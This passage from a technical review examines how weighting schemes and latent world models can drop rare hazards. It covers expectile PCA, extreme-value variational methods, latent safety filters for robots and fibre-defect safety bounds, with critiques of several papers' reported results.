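Giving failures more weight can fail when there are many sensors and few failures. Suppose the machine has 1,000 more sensors that record only noise, all rescaled to variance 1, and the data contain 14 failures among 10,000 readings. Each failure has a noise pattern with a squared length of about 1,000. If each failure has a weight of 101 and the total weight is 11,400, that pattern adds about 9 (1,000 × 101 / 11,400) to the variance along its own direction. The hazard's direction has a variance of only about 2. The leading components therefore mostly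 describe the noise in those 14 readings, which won't recur in the next failure.

### Weighting large reconstruction errors

Expectile PCA needs no labels. It gives more weight to examples that the representation reconstructs badly. The $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $W$ is the number $t$ for which

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\max(W-t,0)] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(t-W,0)].$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ this is the mean, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the largest possible value. Expectile PCA chooses the projection

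$$P = \arg\min_{P^\top P = I}\; e_\tau\!\left(\|X-PP^\top X\|^2\right),$$

where $e_\tau$ is the expectile. Ordinary PCA is the case $\tau = 0.5$.

Tembine states a theorem that, under assumptions that make ordinary PCA lose all information about the label, expectile PCA retains some of it once $\tau$ is close enough to 1. The two-sensor machine is a counterexample. Both readings are Gaussian, so the reconstruction error is a fixed random variable multiplied by the variance of whatever the projection drops. Every expectile of the error is therefore smallest when the projection drops the second reading, as PCA does. Rescaling the readings to equal variance doesn't help either, because two independent Gaussian readings with equal variance have the same distribution along every direction, and without labels the method can't tell which direction to keep.

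According to the proof, the weight concentrates on the rare class as $\tau$ approaches 1, and the informative coordinates then become dominant because they have strictly positive variance within that class. But positive variance alone doesn't make them dominant. Among the machine's failures, the second reading's average square is about 10.8, far below 1,000,000. It is also doubtful that the weight concentrates on the rare class, because large errors can come from outside it. If the projection drops the second reading, a harmless value of −4 produces the same error as a dangerous value of 4.

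PCA minimizes every expectile of the error for any jointly Gaussian data, because every other projection of the same size makes large errors at least as likely. This casts doubt on Tembine's simulation, whose 20 coordinates are all Gaussian. Expectile PCA should have matched ordinary PCA there, apart from sampling error, but Tembine reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for expectile PCA and 0.51 for ordinary PCA. The paper's iterative algorithm may explain the gap. It repeatedly gives badly reconstructed examples more weight and reruns PCA. This inflates the variance along the directions that the current projection drops, so the next round can bring them back even when that makes the expectile worse.

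Expectile PCA can still help when the hazard produces the largest errors. But in the warehouse, losing the obstacle adds only 2.56 to an image's squared error, while the rare and harmless lighting test can add about 2,600. The method would therefore give its extra weight to the lighting test.

### Weighting the cost of decisions

Tembine's third method, exp2PCA, uses labels and costs. It chooses the projection $P$ and a classifier $h$ together:

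$$(P,h) = \arg\min_{P,\,h}\; e_\tau\!\left(C_{h(P^\top X),\,Y}\right),$$

where $C_{ab}$ is the cost of predicting $a$ when the truth is $b$. For the two-sensor machine this works even without rescaling. Keeping the second reading allows a classifier with zero cost, and the first reading's variance doesn't appear in the objective.

For the credit card data, which have 30 attributes per transaction, Tembine set the cost of a missed fraud at 100 and the cost of a false alarm at 1. Each method's output went to a linear classifier. Tail risk in the table is the 0.995-expectile of the cost.

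| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Tail-preserving PCA | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Expectile PCA | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| exp2PCA | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The four methods ranked in the same order on all nine other datasets, which included insurance claims, network intrusions and circuit board defects.

However, the two columns contradict each other. At the stated costs, a tail risk of 0.15 requires a classifier to catch more than 99.5% of frauds while flagging fewer than 0.1% of legitimate transactions. Any such classifier has an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, but the listed value is 0.91. The other three rows have the same problem. Either the risks are on a different scale from the one described or some of the numbers are wrong. If every cost were divided by 100, always raising the alarm would have a tail risk of 0.01, far better than any of the four methods.

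The benchmark also lacks the natural baseline, a classifier that receives all 30 attributes. The scaling of the attributes could also affect the results. Of the 30, 28 are principal components that the dataset's publishers had already computed. The other two, the time in seconds and the amount paid, have far larger variances, so PCA on the unscaled attributes would keep little besides those two. Tembine doesn't report the scaling or the number of components.

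As expected, exp2PCA comes first, because it minimizes the quantity in the last column. It is less clear whether it generalizes from a few hundred frauds. Tembine proves a bound on how far the true tail risk can exceed the risk measured in training, but at $\tau = 0.995$ the bound contains a factor of 40,000. For the fraud data, it allows a gap of more than 500 with any number of components, even though the largest possible cost is 100.

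### Weighting extreme outcomes

When the hazard is an extreme value of a measured quantity, such as the energy dissipated in a turbulent burst, the weight can depend on that value. Rudy and Sapsis proposed losses of this kind for forecasting extreme events in dynamical systems. The basic version divides the squared error by the probability density of the true outcome $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{p(y)}\right].$$

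Suppose the outcome is 10 during a burst, which happens one time in a thousand, and 0 otherwise. Omitting a perfect precursor of bursts from the latent raises the ordinary squared error by only 0.1. With inverse-probability weights, scaled to average 1, bursts carry half the total weight and the same omission raises the loss by 25. Unlike expectile PCA, this loss does not reward reconstructing an unusual input that has no effect on the outcome, such as a lamp's rare flicker.

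Giving rare cases more weight exaggerates the forecasts. If a pattern precedes a burst 1% of the time, the best ordinary forecast is 0.1, but the best forecast under the weighted loss is 9.1. The weighted forecasts still rank situations by danger in the same order, and anyone who knows the weights can convert them back to ordinary ones. But a controller that uses them as averages would brake far too often.

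Variational inference for extremals moves the idea into the latent. Xiu and colleagues assume that extreme values of a few hidden factors cause rare events. Their model trains an encoder and a classifier on the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(y\mid z)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

which has no reconstruction term, so high-variance features that don't predict the label earn nothing.

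The prior $p(z)$ is a standard normal up to its 99th percentile and a generalized Pareto distribution above it. For a broad class of random quantities, values above a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has only two parameters to estimate. Its tail can be heavier than the normal's, which lowers the penalty for placing unusual cases far out. With typical parameters (a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 1), the log density at $z = 6$ is about 11 nats higher than under a standard normal. SIGReg, by contrast, penalized such outlying coordinates.

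The classifier adds up one contribution from each latent coordinate, and each contribution either only rises or only falls as its coordinate grows. This makes the classifier less able to fit chance patterns in a few examples. Xiu and colleagues report better results than existing alternatives on several datasets, including one of COVID-19 patients in which just under 3% died.

Qian, Tao and Xu (2026), in *Variational Inference of Extremes for Rare Event Modeling*, test a closely related method, VI-REM. It replaces the Pareto tail with a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random values, and multiplies the label term by the number of normal examples per rare one. They trained it on half of the credit card data with a latent of only two numbers, then added random noise to the test transactions. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing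 would score about 0.002.

| Method | Clean | Noise | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-REM | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard examples) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Oversampling frauds | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| MAML (a method for learning from few examples) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

On clean data, VI-REM barely improves on focal loss. Its advantage appears under noise, and even there MAML matches it at the strongest level.

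Experiments on handwritten digits, with one digit as the rare class (100 training images), help separate the effects of the method's components. On upright digits, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 with either the extreme-value prior or a Gaussian prior. On rotated test images, it was 0.71 with the extreme-value prior and 0.36 with the Gaussian. The second result favors the extreme-value prior, but the 0.71 depended on the size of the latent. With three or five latent numbers instead of two, the full model scored only 0.38 and 0.43 on rotated digits. A version with the class weight reduced to 5 scored 0.32 even on upright digits, although it is unclear from the paper whether that version also lacked the other components.

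### What extra weight takes from other states

A rare state can have a place in the latent and still occupy very little of it. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation and optimization*, analyses VAEs trained on data with several classes, each represented by one typical image. In an ideally trained model, the latents have a mean of zero and an average squared value of 1 along every coordinate. The KL penalty then reduces to

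$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \pi_j \ln\det\Sigma_j + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of class $j$ and $\Sigma_j$ is the covariance of its region of the latent space. Larger regions lower the penalty, but each counts in proportion to its class's frequency. In a two-dimensional latent, halving the width of a region that holds half the data raises the penalty by 0.69 nats. For a one-in-a-thousand class, it raises the penalty by 0.0014.

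Rare states can form small isolated clusters, collect in the boundary between two common classes or stay merged with another class, depending on how frequent they are and how closely they resemble common states. If no other class overlaps a rare state's cluster, the decoder reproduces that state accurately. But random samples from the prior seldom land in the cluster, and in a world model a small prediction error could move a forecast out of it. Checking how well the rare examples are reconstructed wouldn't reveal either problem.

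Upweighting a rare class makes it count as a larger share of the data, but the total spread stays fixed. Suppose a one-in-a-thousand state lies three units from the centre along a coordinate whose average squared value is fixed at 1. The state contributes 0.009 to that average. If weighting raises its share to 10%, the same position contributes 0.9. The encoder then has to move the rare state closer to the centre or squeeze the other classes together, making them overlap more and lose detail.

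The analysis also suggests that weighting can help training separate rare states from common ones. When classes have unequal frequencies, separating them can be the better solution even though the merged solution is stable against small changes, so training can get stuck with the states merged. In the earlier example, a jump of 10 in one reading out of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the variance, far below the VAE's collapse threshold of 1 at $\beta\sigma^2 = 1$. Giving the rare state 2% of the weight raises that contribution to about 2, which makes the merged solution unstable. Once the encoder has separated the states, it may keep them apart even if training then returns to the original weights.

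These results are for idealized classes. In a small test on handwritten zeros and ones, stronger regularisation pulled the two classes together, as predicted, but the measured boundary between them narrowed when the theory predicted it would widen. Kalinin measured the boundary from the centres of the encoded distributions and left out their spread, which may explain this mismatch.

### Weighting features by reward

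In reinforcement learning, the reward can indicate which features matter. A value-equivalent model has to predict rewards and long-run returns correctly but not images. Bisimulation is a stricter, state-by-state version. It merges two states only if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. A graded form defines the distance between two states as

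$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Big[\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts the future, and $W_d$ is the average distance between the next states when matched as closely as possible.

In this method, the size of a failure's penalty directly affects the latent. If the same actions lead to a penalty of 1,000 ten steps later from one state but no penalty from another, the two states are at least 904 apart with $\gamma = 0.99$, however similar their images look. If the model has never observed the penalty, the estimated distance can be zero, and merging the states then counts as correct.

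*RePo* combines this idea with a limit on information. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, train a latent to solve

$$\max\; I(z_{1:T};\,r_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(z_{1:T};\,o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T}) < \epsilon,$$

where $o$ stands for the images, $r$ for the rewards and $a$ for the actions. In practice, the model makes two guesses about the next latent, one with the new image and one from the previous latent and action alone, and pays for the KL divergence between them. A background television makes the guesses differ, so keeping it is expensive. A random feature is worth its price only if it helps to predict reward. This should preserve the random patch that decided the reward in Pendharkar's environment, which an ordinary JEPA dropped.

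The same trade-off applies to the random warning lamp that lights up in one frame in a thousand. Keeping it adds about 0.008 nats per frame, multiplied by the weight on the information limit, to the training loss. If an accident with a penalty of 10 follows each time and the assumed reward noise has variance 1, the lamp improves the reward prediction by about 0.05 nats per frame, which far outweighs the added loss at a weight of 1. If the recorded rewards contain no such accident, the lamp doesn't improve the prediction, and removing it lowers the loss.

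*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before the encoder receives it. The model divides a 64-by-64 image into 64 square patches and multiplies each by an attention value between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps total attention low, while an inverse-dynamics loss stops the model from ignoring everything. The attention therefore depends mainly on relevance to the agent's actions and less on reward. Islam and Huber point out that reward prediction alone often gives too little signal to learn a good visual representation.

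On six simulated control tasks with a random photograph behind the robot at every step, *TaskSense* had an average return of 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3, the reconstruction-based world model it builds on. With plain backgrounds, it scored 708 against DreamerV3's 777, and on one running task it scored 474 against 724. *TaskSense* describes the plain-background results as matching DreamerV3, which overstates them. When the simulated cheetah ran, the model's attention focused on its legs and suppressed its torso and the background.

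That is useful for running but risks missing anything new, because the model computes attention from the previous latent. An obstacle that has just appeared therefore can't increase the attention on its own patch. If that patch has an attention value of 0.05, an obstacle that changes the brightness by 0.4 reaches the encoder as a change of 0.02. Islam and Huber acknowledge that features that reveal actions may differ from those that matter for long-term reward. For example, an obstacle that the robot hasn't yet touched can matter for reward without revealing the robot's actions.

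### Wrong labels and missing hazards

Weighting by label also magnifies labelling errors. If one reading in 10,000 is a true failure and annotators mislabel one normal reading in 1,000 as a failure, about ten of every eleven readings that receive extra weight are normal. Qian and colleagues cite earlier criticism that reweighting can be numerically unstable, and that losses modified to favour rare classes can overfit because of label noise. Expectile PCA doesn't use labels, but it can give readings from a broken sensor the same priority as readings from a real emergency. Tembine warns that values of $\tau$ very close to 1 amplify sampling noise.

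None of these methods can weight a hazard that the data don't contain. A one-in-a-million state has a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 independent observations. Reward-driven methods can miss a hazard even when the images contain it, if every recorded episode ended before the damage or the operator always intervened in time.

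## What happens to a safety check when the representation omits the hazard?

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's controller proposes and substitutes a backup action when it predicts a failure. Traditional filters need an engineer to specify the physical state, its equations of motion and the states that count as failures. A latent safety filter uses a world model's latent representation instead, so it can cover failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling or overheating, but only if the representation contains the information that distinguishes them from safe states.

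### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter starts with a failure classifier, which learns from recordings with safe and unsafe labels. The classifier turns a latent $z$ into a margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The current margin isn't enough by itself, because a robot can be safe now but already moving too fast to stop. The filter therefore uses the world model to predict what happens next. One common design learns a value function,

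$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z_a)\Big\},$$

where $z_a$ is the predicted latent after action $a$. The value is the lowest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from then on. (Training uses a version with a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes the calculation converge.) The filter executes the proposed action if the value of the predicted next latent is above a threshold. Otherwise it executes the backup action, which is the action with the highest value.

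Suppose a robot is driving towards a crate and its margin is 0.8. If it accelerates, the margin will later fall to −0.2 even with full braking. If it holds its speed, braking can keep the margin above 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter lets the robot hold its speed but makes it brake when the controller proposes accelerating.

A simpler design, model-predictive shielding, runs a short planned sequence of actions through the world model and finds the highest predicted probability of failure. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the robot switches to a fixed fallback, such as stopping.

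In both designs, omitting the hazard from the representation can delay or prevent the alarm. In the first design, it can also corrupt the backup action, because the filter learns that action entirely from predicted futures.

### A backup action that leaves the wax on the heat

The pan-of-wax study shows both problems. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy first posted it in 2025 as *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* and later extended it. The arm's controller held the pan over the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened. The researchers ran 20 trials with each of three filters. They used the average brightness of the infrared image to measure how hot the wax was when the filter intervened, and counted anything above 0.75 as overheating.

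| Filter | Lifted the pan | Infrared brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared cameras | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour camera, with infrared images used in training | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

Late alarms probably explain only some of the colour-only filter's failures, since it intervened at 0.59 on average, well below the limit. The larger problem was the backup action, which usually didn't lift the pan. As Kim and colleagues point out, a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how.

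Their simulation of a simpler system suggests how training produces such a backup. A vehicle heats up while on a hot disk, cools down elsewhere, and fails if it gets too hot. In the colour images, the vehicle looks the same at every temperature while on the disk, and an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves. In these data, staying on the disk never leads to a visible failure, but leaving sometimes does. The colour-only filter therefore learned to stop on the disk, which looked like the safest action, and the vehicle overheated without the camera ever showing a failure. A filter that also received infrared images learned to accelerate off the disk.

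### Spills that a model can recognize but not foresee

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, meaning that the latent can't be used to tell whether the current state is safe. In a prediction gap, the latent can be used to detect a failure once it has happened but not to predict it.

In one experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either filled with rice or empty. The camera showed rice on the table after a spill, but not whether there was any in the bottle. Touch sensors in the gripper provided some evidence of that. For many of the action sequences that caused a spill, a model that used only the camera predicted a lower probability of failure than one that also used touch.

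A standard test of prediction accuracy barely revealed the problem. On 16-step predictions, the camera-only model had an F1 score of 0.988, compared with 0.991 for the model that also used touch. The scores were close because the models disagreed in only about 1% of cases. In those cases, the camera-only model was right 25% of the time and the model with touch was right 75% of the time.

### Measuring what the latent reveals about safety

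To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the encoder's output and the safety label. Their probe outputs the probability that the current state is unsafe, and they use separate data to correct probabilities that are systematically too confident or too cautious. The estimate comes from the inequality

$$I(Y;X) \geq H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y\mid X)\big],$$

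where $Y$ is the label, $X$ is the observation and $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the result on a simple scale. A probe that always outputs the overall frequency of failure scores 0, and one that is always right and fully certain scores 1.

In the wax task, colour images scored 0.221 on this scale and infrared images 0.801 (the 22% and 80% reported earlier). The colour probe's plain accuracy was 87.0% and its balanced accuracy was 62.6%, which implies that it correctly classified only 25% to 38% of the moments in one class, presumably the unsafe one.

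The score is a lower bound, so a stronger probe might find more information. The hardware estimate is also rough because it came from only four test recordings. But the gap between colour and infrared is large, and the simulated vehicle showed a similar gap, with scores of 0.182 and 0.909.

### Two remedies and their cost in caution

The first remedy uses the extra sensor only during training. The encoder receives colour images, but the decoder reconstructs both colour and infrared images. The resulting filter, the last one in the wax table, lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its mutual-information score was only 0.15. The low score makes sense because training can't make a colour image show the temperature. The model could still learn from the infrared images that lifting a pan tends to cool it, which is enough to choose the right backup action.

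Without a temperature reading, though, this filter couldn't time its interventions well. It lifted the pan at a brightness of 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter with an infrared camera, and the timing varied much more. The trials also didn't measure how much the filter would disrupt useful work. The controller did nothing except hold the pan over the heat, so a backup that lifted the pan every time would also have scored 100%.

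The second remedy, conformal calibration, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the alarm threshold using recorded failures. Kim and colleagues collected 50 spills, ranked them by the model's predicted failure probability, and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest. A new spill from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or about 12%. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the camera-only model, because the camera-only model had predicted such low probabilities for real spills.

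| Bottle | Pours allowed, camera only | Pours allowed, camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Calibration brought both filters close to the 12% target for filled bottles, but the camera-only filter also blocked 82% of harmless pours. Its decisions hardly depended on whether the bottle contained rice, as we would expect if its latent omits that information. When a filter's scores have the same distribution for safe and unsafe actions, any threshold that blocks 88% of the unsafe actions also blocks 88% of the safe ones.

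Rare hazards also make calibration difficult, because it needs recorded failures. Even setting the alarm threshold at the lowest score among $n$ recorded failures guarantees only that the miss rate is at most $1/(n+1)$. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% therefore takes at least 99 recorded failures, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

### Watching for unfamiliar states and prediction errors

Some filters also watch for signs that the world model is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains several networks to predict the next latent. The networks tend to disagree where the training data are sparse, and the filter treats strong disagreement as a failure it must prevent. In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. The failure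 rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter, and 20% with this one. The drop in failures again came with more caution. The filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and 8% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 1%.

This method addresses unfamiliar situations rather than omitted hazards. If the encoder gives a blocked aisle the same latent as an empty one, the latent looks familiar and the blockage can't make the networks' predictions disagree. Seo and colleagues caution that a familiar state doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

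Networks can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low and the car crashed. Their own filter measures the error between each predicted latent and the latent that the encoder computes from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and takes the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery area the errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

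Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. But they describe their method as reactive, and a prediction error can reveal a hidden hazard only after the hazard changes the latent. If the latent omits a crate in the robot's path, predictions may remain accurate until the robot hits the crate.

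### A failure that no monitor of the latent can detect

A hidden hazard may never affect the latent at all, as in the two-coordinate system that Mootz and colleagues constructed in *Latent Safety Filters*. With an action $u$, its equations are

$$\dot x_1 = u + c\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - k\,x_2.$$

The encoder keeps only $x_1$, so $z = x_1$. With the values from their numerical example, true safety is

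$$h(x) = 1 - x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2,$$

and the system is unsafe when $h$ is negative. Set $c = 0$, so that the hidden coordinate doesn't affect the visible one. The latent then follows $\dot z = u$ exactly, and a world model that has learned this rule makes no errors. If $k$ is negative, the hidden coordinate grows on its own.

Two runs with $k = -1$ use a controller that outputs zero whenever $z = 0$. The first starts at $(0, 0)$ and stays there, so $h$ is always 1. The second starts at $(0, 0.01)$. Its hidden coordinate grows as $0.01e^t$, so the system becomes unsafe after about 5.3 time units, and $h$ falls to about −109 after ten.

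No monitor that receives only latents and actions can tell these runs apart. Both runs start with the same latent, so a controller that acts on the latent chooses the same action in both. The latent's motion depends only on that action, so the two latents remain equal and the controller keeps choosing equal actions. The monitor therefore gets identical inputs throughout and must produce identical outputs, so any alarm it raises in the second run also occurs in the first, where it is false.

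Prediction error is zero in both runs, so the method of Cao and Bansal would not react. Recalibrating the threshold doesn't help either.

The same example rules out a safety certificate, which is a function $\phi(z)$ that never exceeds the true safety of any reachable state with latent $z$. In the second run, the latent stays at 0 while $h$ falls without limit, so no finite value of $\phi(0)$ is low enough.

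The function $1-z$ nevertheless passes the usual checks on the latent model. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a latent safety guarantee can carry over to the physical system with a margin for model error. This example doesn't contradict that theorem, which certifies a latent only if no unsafe state shares it, because every latent here is shared by at least one unsafe state.

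### When a filter can tolerate the loss

The impossibility result requires a hidden direction that never affects the latent, grows without limit, and reduces safety without limit. Changing any one of these conditions can make a guarantee possible.

If $c$ isn't zero, the hidden coordinate $x_2$ affects how the latent moves, so a monitor can compute it as $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$. But when $c$ is close to zero, this calculation is sensitive to noise. With $c = 0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the measured $\dot z$ becomes an error of 1 in $x_2$, which shifts the estimate of $h$ by 0.5.

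A fixed margin is enough if the hidden coordinate $x_2$ can lower the safety function by only a limited amount. For example, suppose the safety function used $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.5, in place of $\tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. Keeping $z$ below 0.5 would then keep the system safe, even though $x_2$ still grows without limit.

A finite margin also exists if the hidden coordinate is stable, because it then stays within limits. To measure how large the margin has to be, Mootz and colleagues use the fibre of a latent, the set of physical states that share it. They choose one reference state $x_z$ on each fibre and define the fibre defect as

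$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the states on that fibre that the system can actually reach. The defect is the most that true safety can fall below its reference value while the latent stays the same. States safer than the reference don't add to it, and neither does lost information that has no effect on safety.

They calculated the defect for the two-coordinate system with $z$ fixed at 0.5 and the hidden coordinate starting anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. The reference state has $x_2 = 0$, so the latent check always gives a safety of 0.5. When $k$ is positive, the hidden coordinate settles towards $0.5/k$.

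| Stability $k$ | Upper limit of the hidden coordinate | Fibre defect | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | None |

The third row shows that a stable hidden coordinate can still cause a failure. A finite defect only means that some margin would be large enough, and here the required margin is larger than the 0.5 available.

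### The transfer bound

A filter can enforce safety through a barrier, a function $\phi(z)$ that it tries to keep above zero by letting it fall no faster than $\alpha\phi$. The faster the barrier may fall, the closer the system can get to the limit before the filter intervenes. Let $\gamma$ be the largest error in the world model's predicted rate of change of the latent, and let $L$ be the barrier's steepest slope. Suppose also that $\phi(z)$ never exceeds the true safety of the reference state on the same fibre. Mootz and colleagues prove that, if the barrier starts at or above $-L\gamma/\alpha$,

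$$h(x(t)) \;\geq\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\geq\; -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest fibre defect over all reachable latents.

The first term on the right covers errors in the world model. Such an error changes the barrier's rate of fall by at most $L\gamma$, so the true rate satisfies

$$\dot\phi \geq -\alpha\phi - L\gamma.$$

When $\phi$ reaches $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero and the barrier can't fall any further. The second term accounts for the information the encoder lost. The actual state is at most $\bar D$ less safe than the reference state, whose safety is at least $\phi$.

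The bound doesn't yet guarantee safety because its lower limit is negative. The filter has to subtract both margins from its barrier and keep the result above zero, which is possible only if the available actions allow it. With margins of 0.1 for model error and 0.3 for the fibre defect, for example, the filter would start enforcing its limit at $\phi = 0.4$ instead of 0. If the margins add up to more than the barrier's highest value, the filter can't certify any state.

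For linear systems, under some further conditions, such a guarantee exists exactly when every hidden direction that affects safety decays to zero. This requirement is weaker than detectability.

### Results on a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues applied these ideas to a simulated cart and pole, where the cart has to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. One encoder kept only the pole's angle and its speed of rotation. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so this latent can be predicted perfectly. In two runs, the pole started with the same tilt, but one cart started at rest in the centre and the other 1.5 metres away, moving outward. The latents and actions were identical throughout. The second cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the first left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

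They also trained 60 small neural encoders to compress the four state variables into two numbers. Half had an additional training objective that required the cart's position to be readable from those two numbers.

| Measurement | Ordinary encoders | Encoders with position readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Mean of the largest latent-model errors | 0.96 | 1.29 |
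| Median estimated fibre defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders for which the bound left any certifiable region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error did not reveal the loss of position information, since it was slightly higher for the encoders that had kept the position. The average reading error was also misleading. An error of 0.139 metres changes the safety value by only about 0.07, but a fibre defect of 0.803 corresponds to a difference in position of about 1.6 metres. In the ordinary encoders, some states near the centre of the track had almost the same latent as states about 1.5 metres away.

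The last row depends partly on the choice of $\alpha$. The bound was useful for 29 of the 30 readout encoders with $\alpha = 4$, but for only 3 with $\alpha = 1$. It was useless for the ordinary encoders at every setting tested.

The bound also didn't predict which encoders would fail, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track. The one that failed, an ordinary encoder, isn't in the table. When its cart reached the edge of the track, its barrier value was 0.26, although the true safety value there is 0.

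These encoders received the physical state directly, and the experiment never ran a filter with the required margins. Estimating the fibre defect also requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. For that case, Mootz and colleagues later proposed the overlap, a measure that requires only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe.

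## How can one test whether a representation has kept a hazard?

The most direct test is to change only the hazard and see whether the system's decision changes. Researchers more often report broader measures, such as how well a model reconstructs images, predicts the next latent or performs its task, and how evenly its latents spread over their dimensions. A model can score well on all of these even when its encoder has lost a hazard.

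### Reconstruction, prediction and effective rank

*Mind the Gap* (2026) trains a decoder on the latents of a finished world model and uses the decoded images as a sanity check. The images preserve the scene's main geometry and the agent's position, which is reasonable evidence that the latents haven't lost all visual information, and the paper uses it only for that. It would be weak evidence that the latents kept a small obstacle like the one in the warehouse, because losing the obstacle barely changes the reconstruction error.

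Prediction error can even improve when an encoder drops something. Toso and colleagues proved that it can reach zero with every unstable direction missing.

Effective rank measures how many directions the latents use. Its ingredients are the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of latents, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal directions if the latents have mean zero:

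$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

*IConE* (2026) explains that effective rank ranges from 1, when all latents lie along one direction, to the number of dimensions, when they spread equally along all of them. A low value shows that the encoder has collapsed, but a high value doesn't show what the encoder kept. Suppose a latent has 20 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and a 21st that is 1 when a one-in-a-thousand obstacle is present and 0 otherwise. Removing the obstacle's coordinate lowers the effective rank only from about 20.14 to 20.

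Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, found that effective rank can rise while an encoder loses features. Kakati used a simulator to generate each image from three known numbers, and measured throughout training how well linear readouts recovered them. The encoders trained with LeJEPA, which combines SIGReg with a penalty for giving different latents to two images that share those numbers. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readouts improved and then abruptly got worse, nearly always because one combination of the three numbers became hard to recover. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and effective rank rose.

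In every affected run, the version of the encoder with the lowest loss or the highest effective rank came from after the decline had started. Selecting it lowered $R^2$, the share of variance that the readouts recover, by a median of 0.21. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. Even the best ones, chosen with hindsight, detected only about a third of the declines in time.

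This result comes from one image generator with small encoders, and only three of ten runs showed a decline when Kakati gave SIGReg its recommended weight. The combination that seemed lost may still have been present in a form that the readouts couldn't recover.

### Losing the variation within categories

A more complete loss occurred in a JEPA for graphs. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) split 57,903 scientific papers into parts such as claims, methods and results. They trained the model to predict the latent of a hidden part from the paper's other parts. A linear probe identified a paper's field from among 488 with 87.1% accuracy, and the effective rank was 18 to 47 out of 128, so by the usual standards the encoder had not collapsed.

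But the model's prediction did no better than chance at finding the hidden part among all the papers, recovering 0.00 of about 14.4 bits. Simply averaging the text features of the visible parts recovered 13.9 to 14.3 bits, depending on the text encoder.

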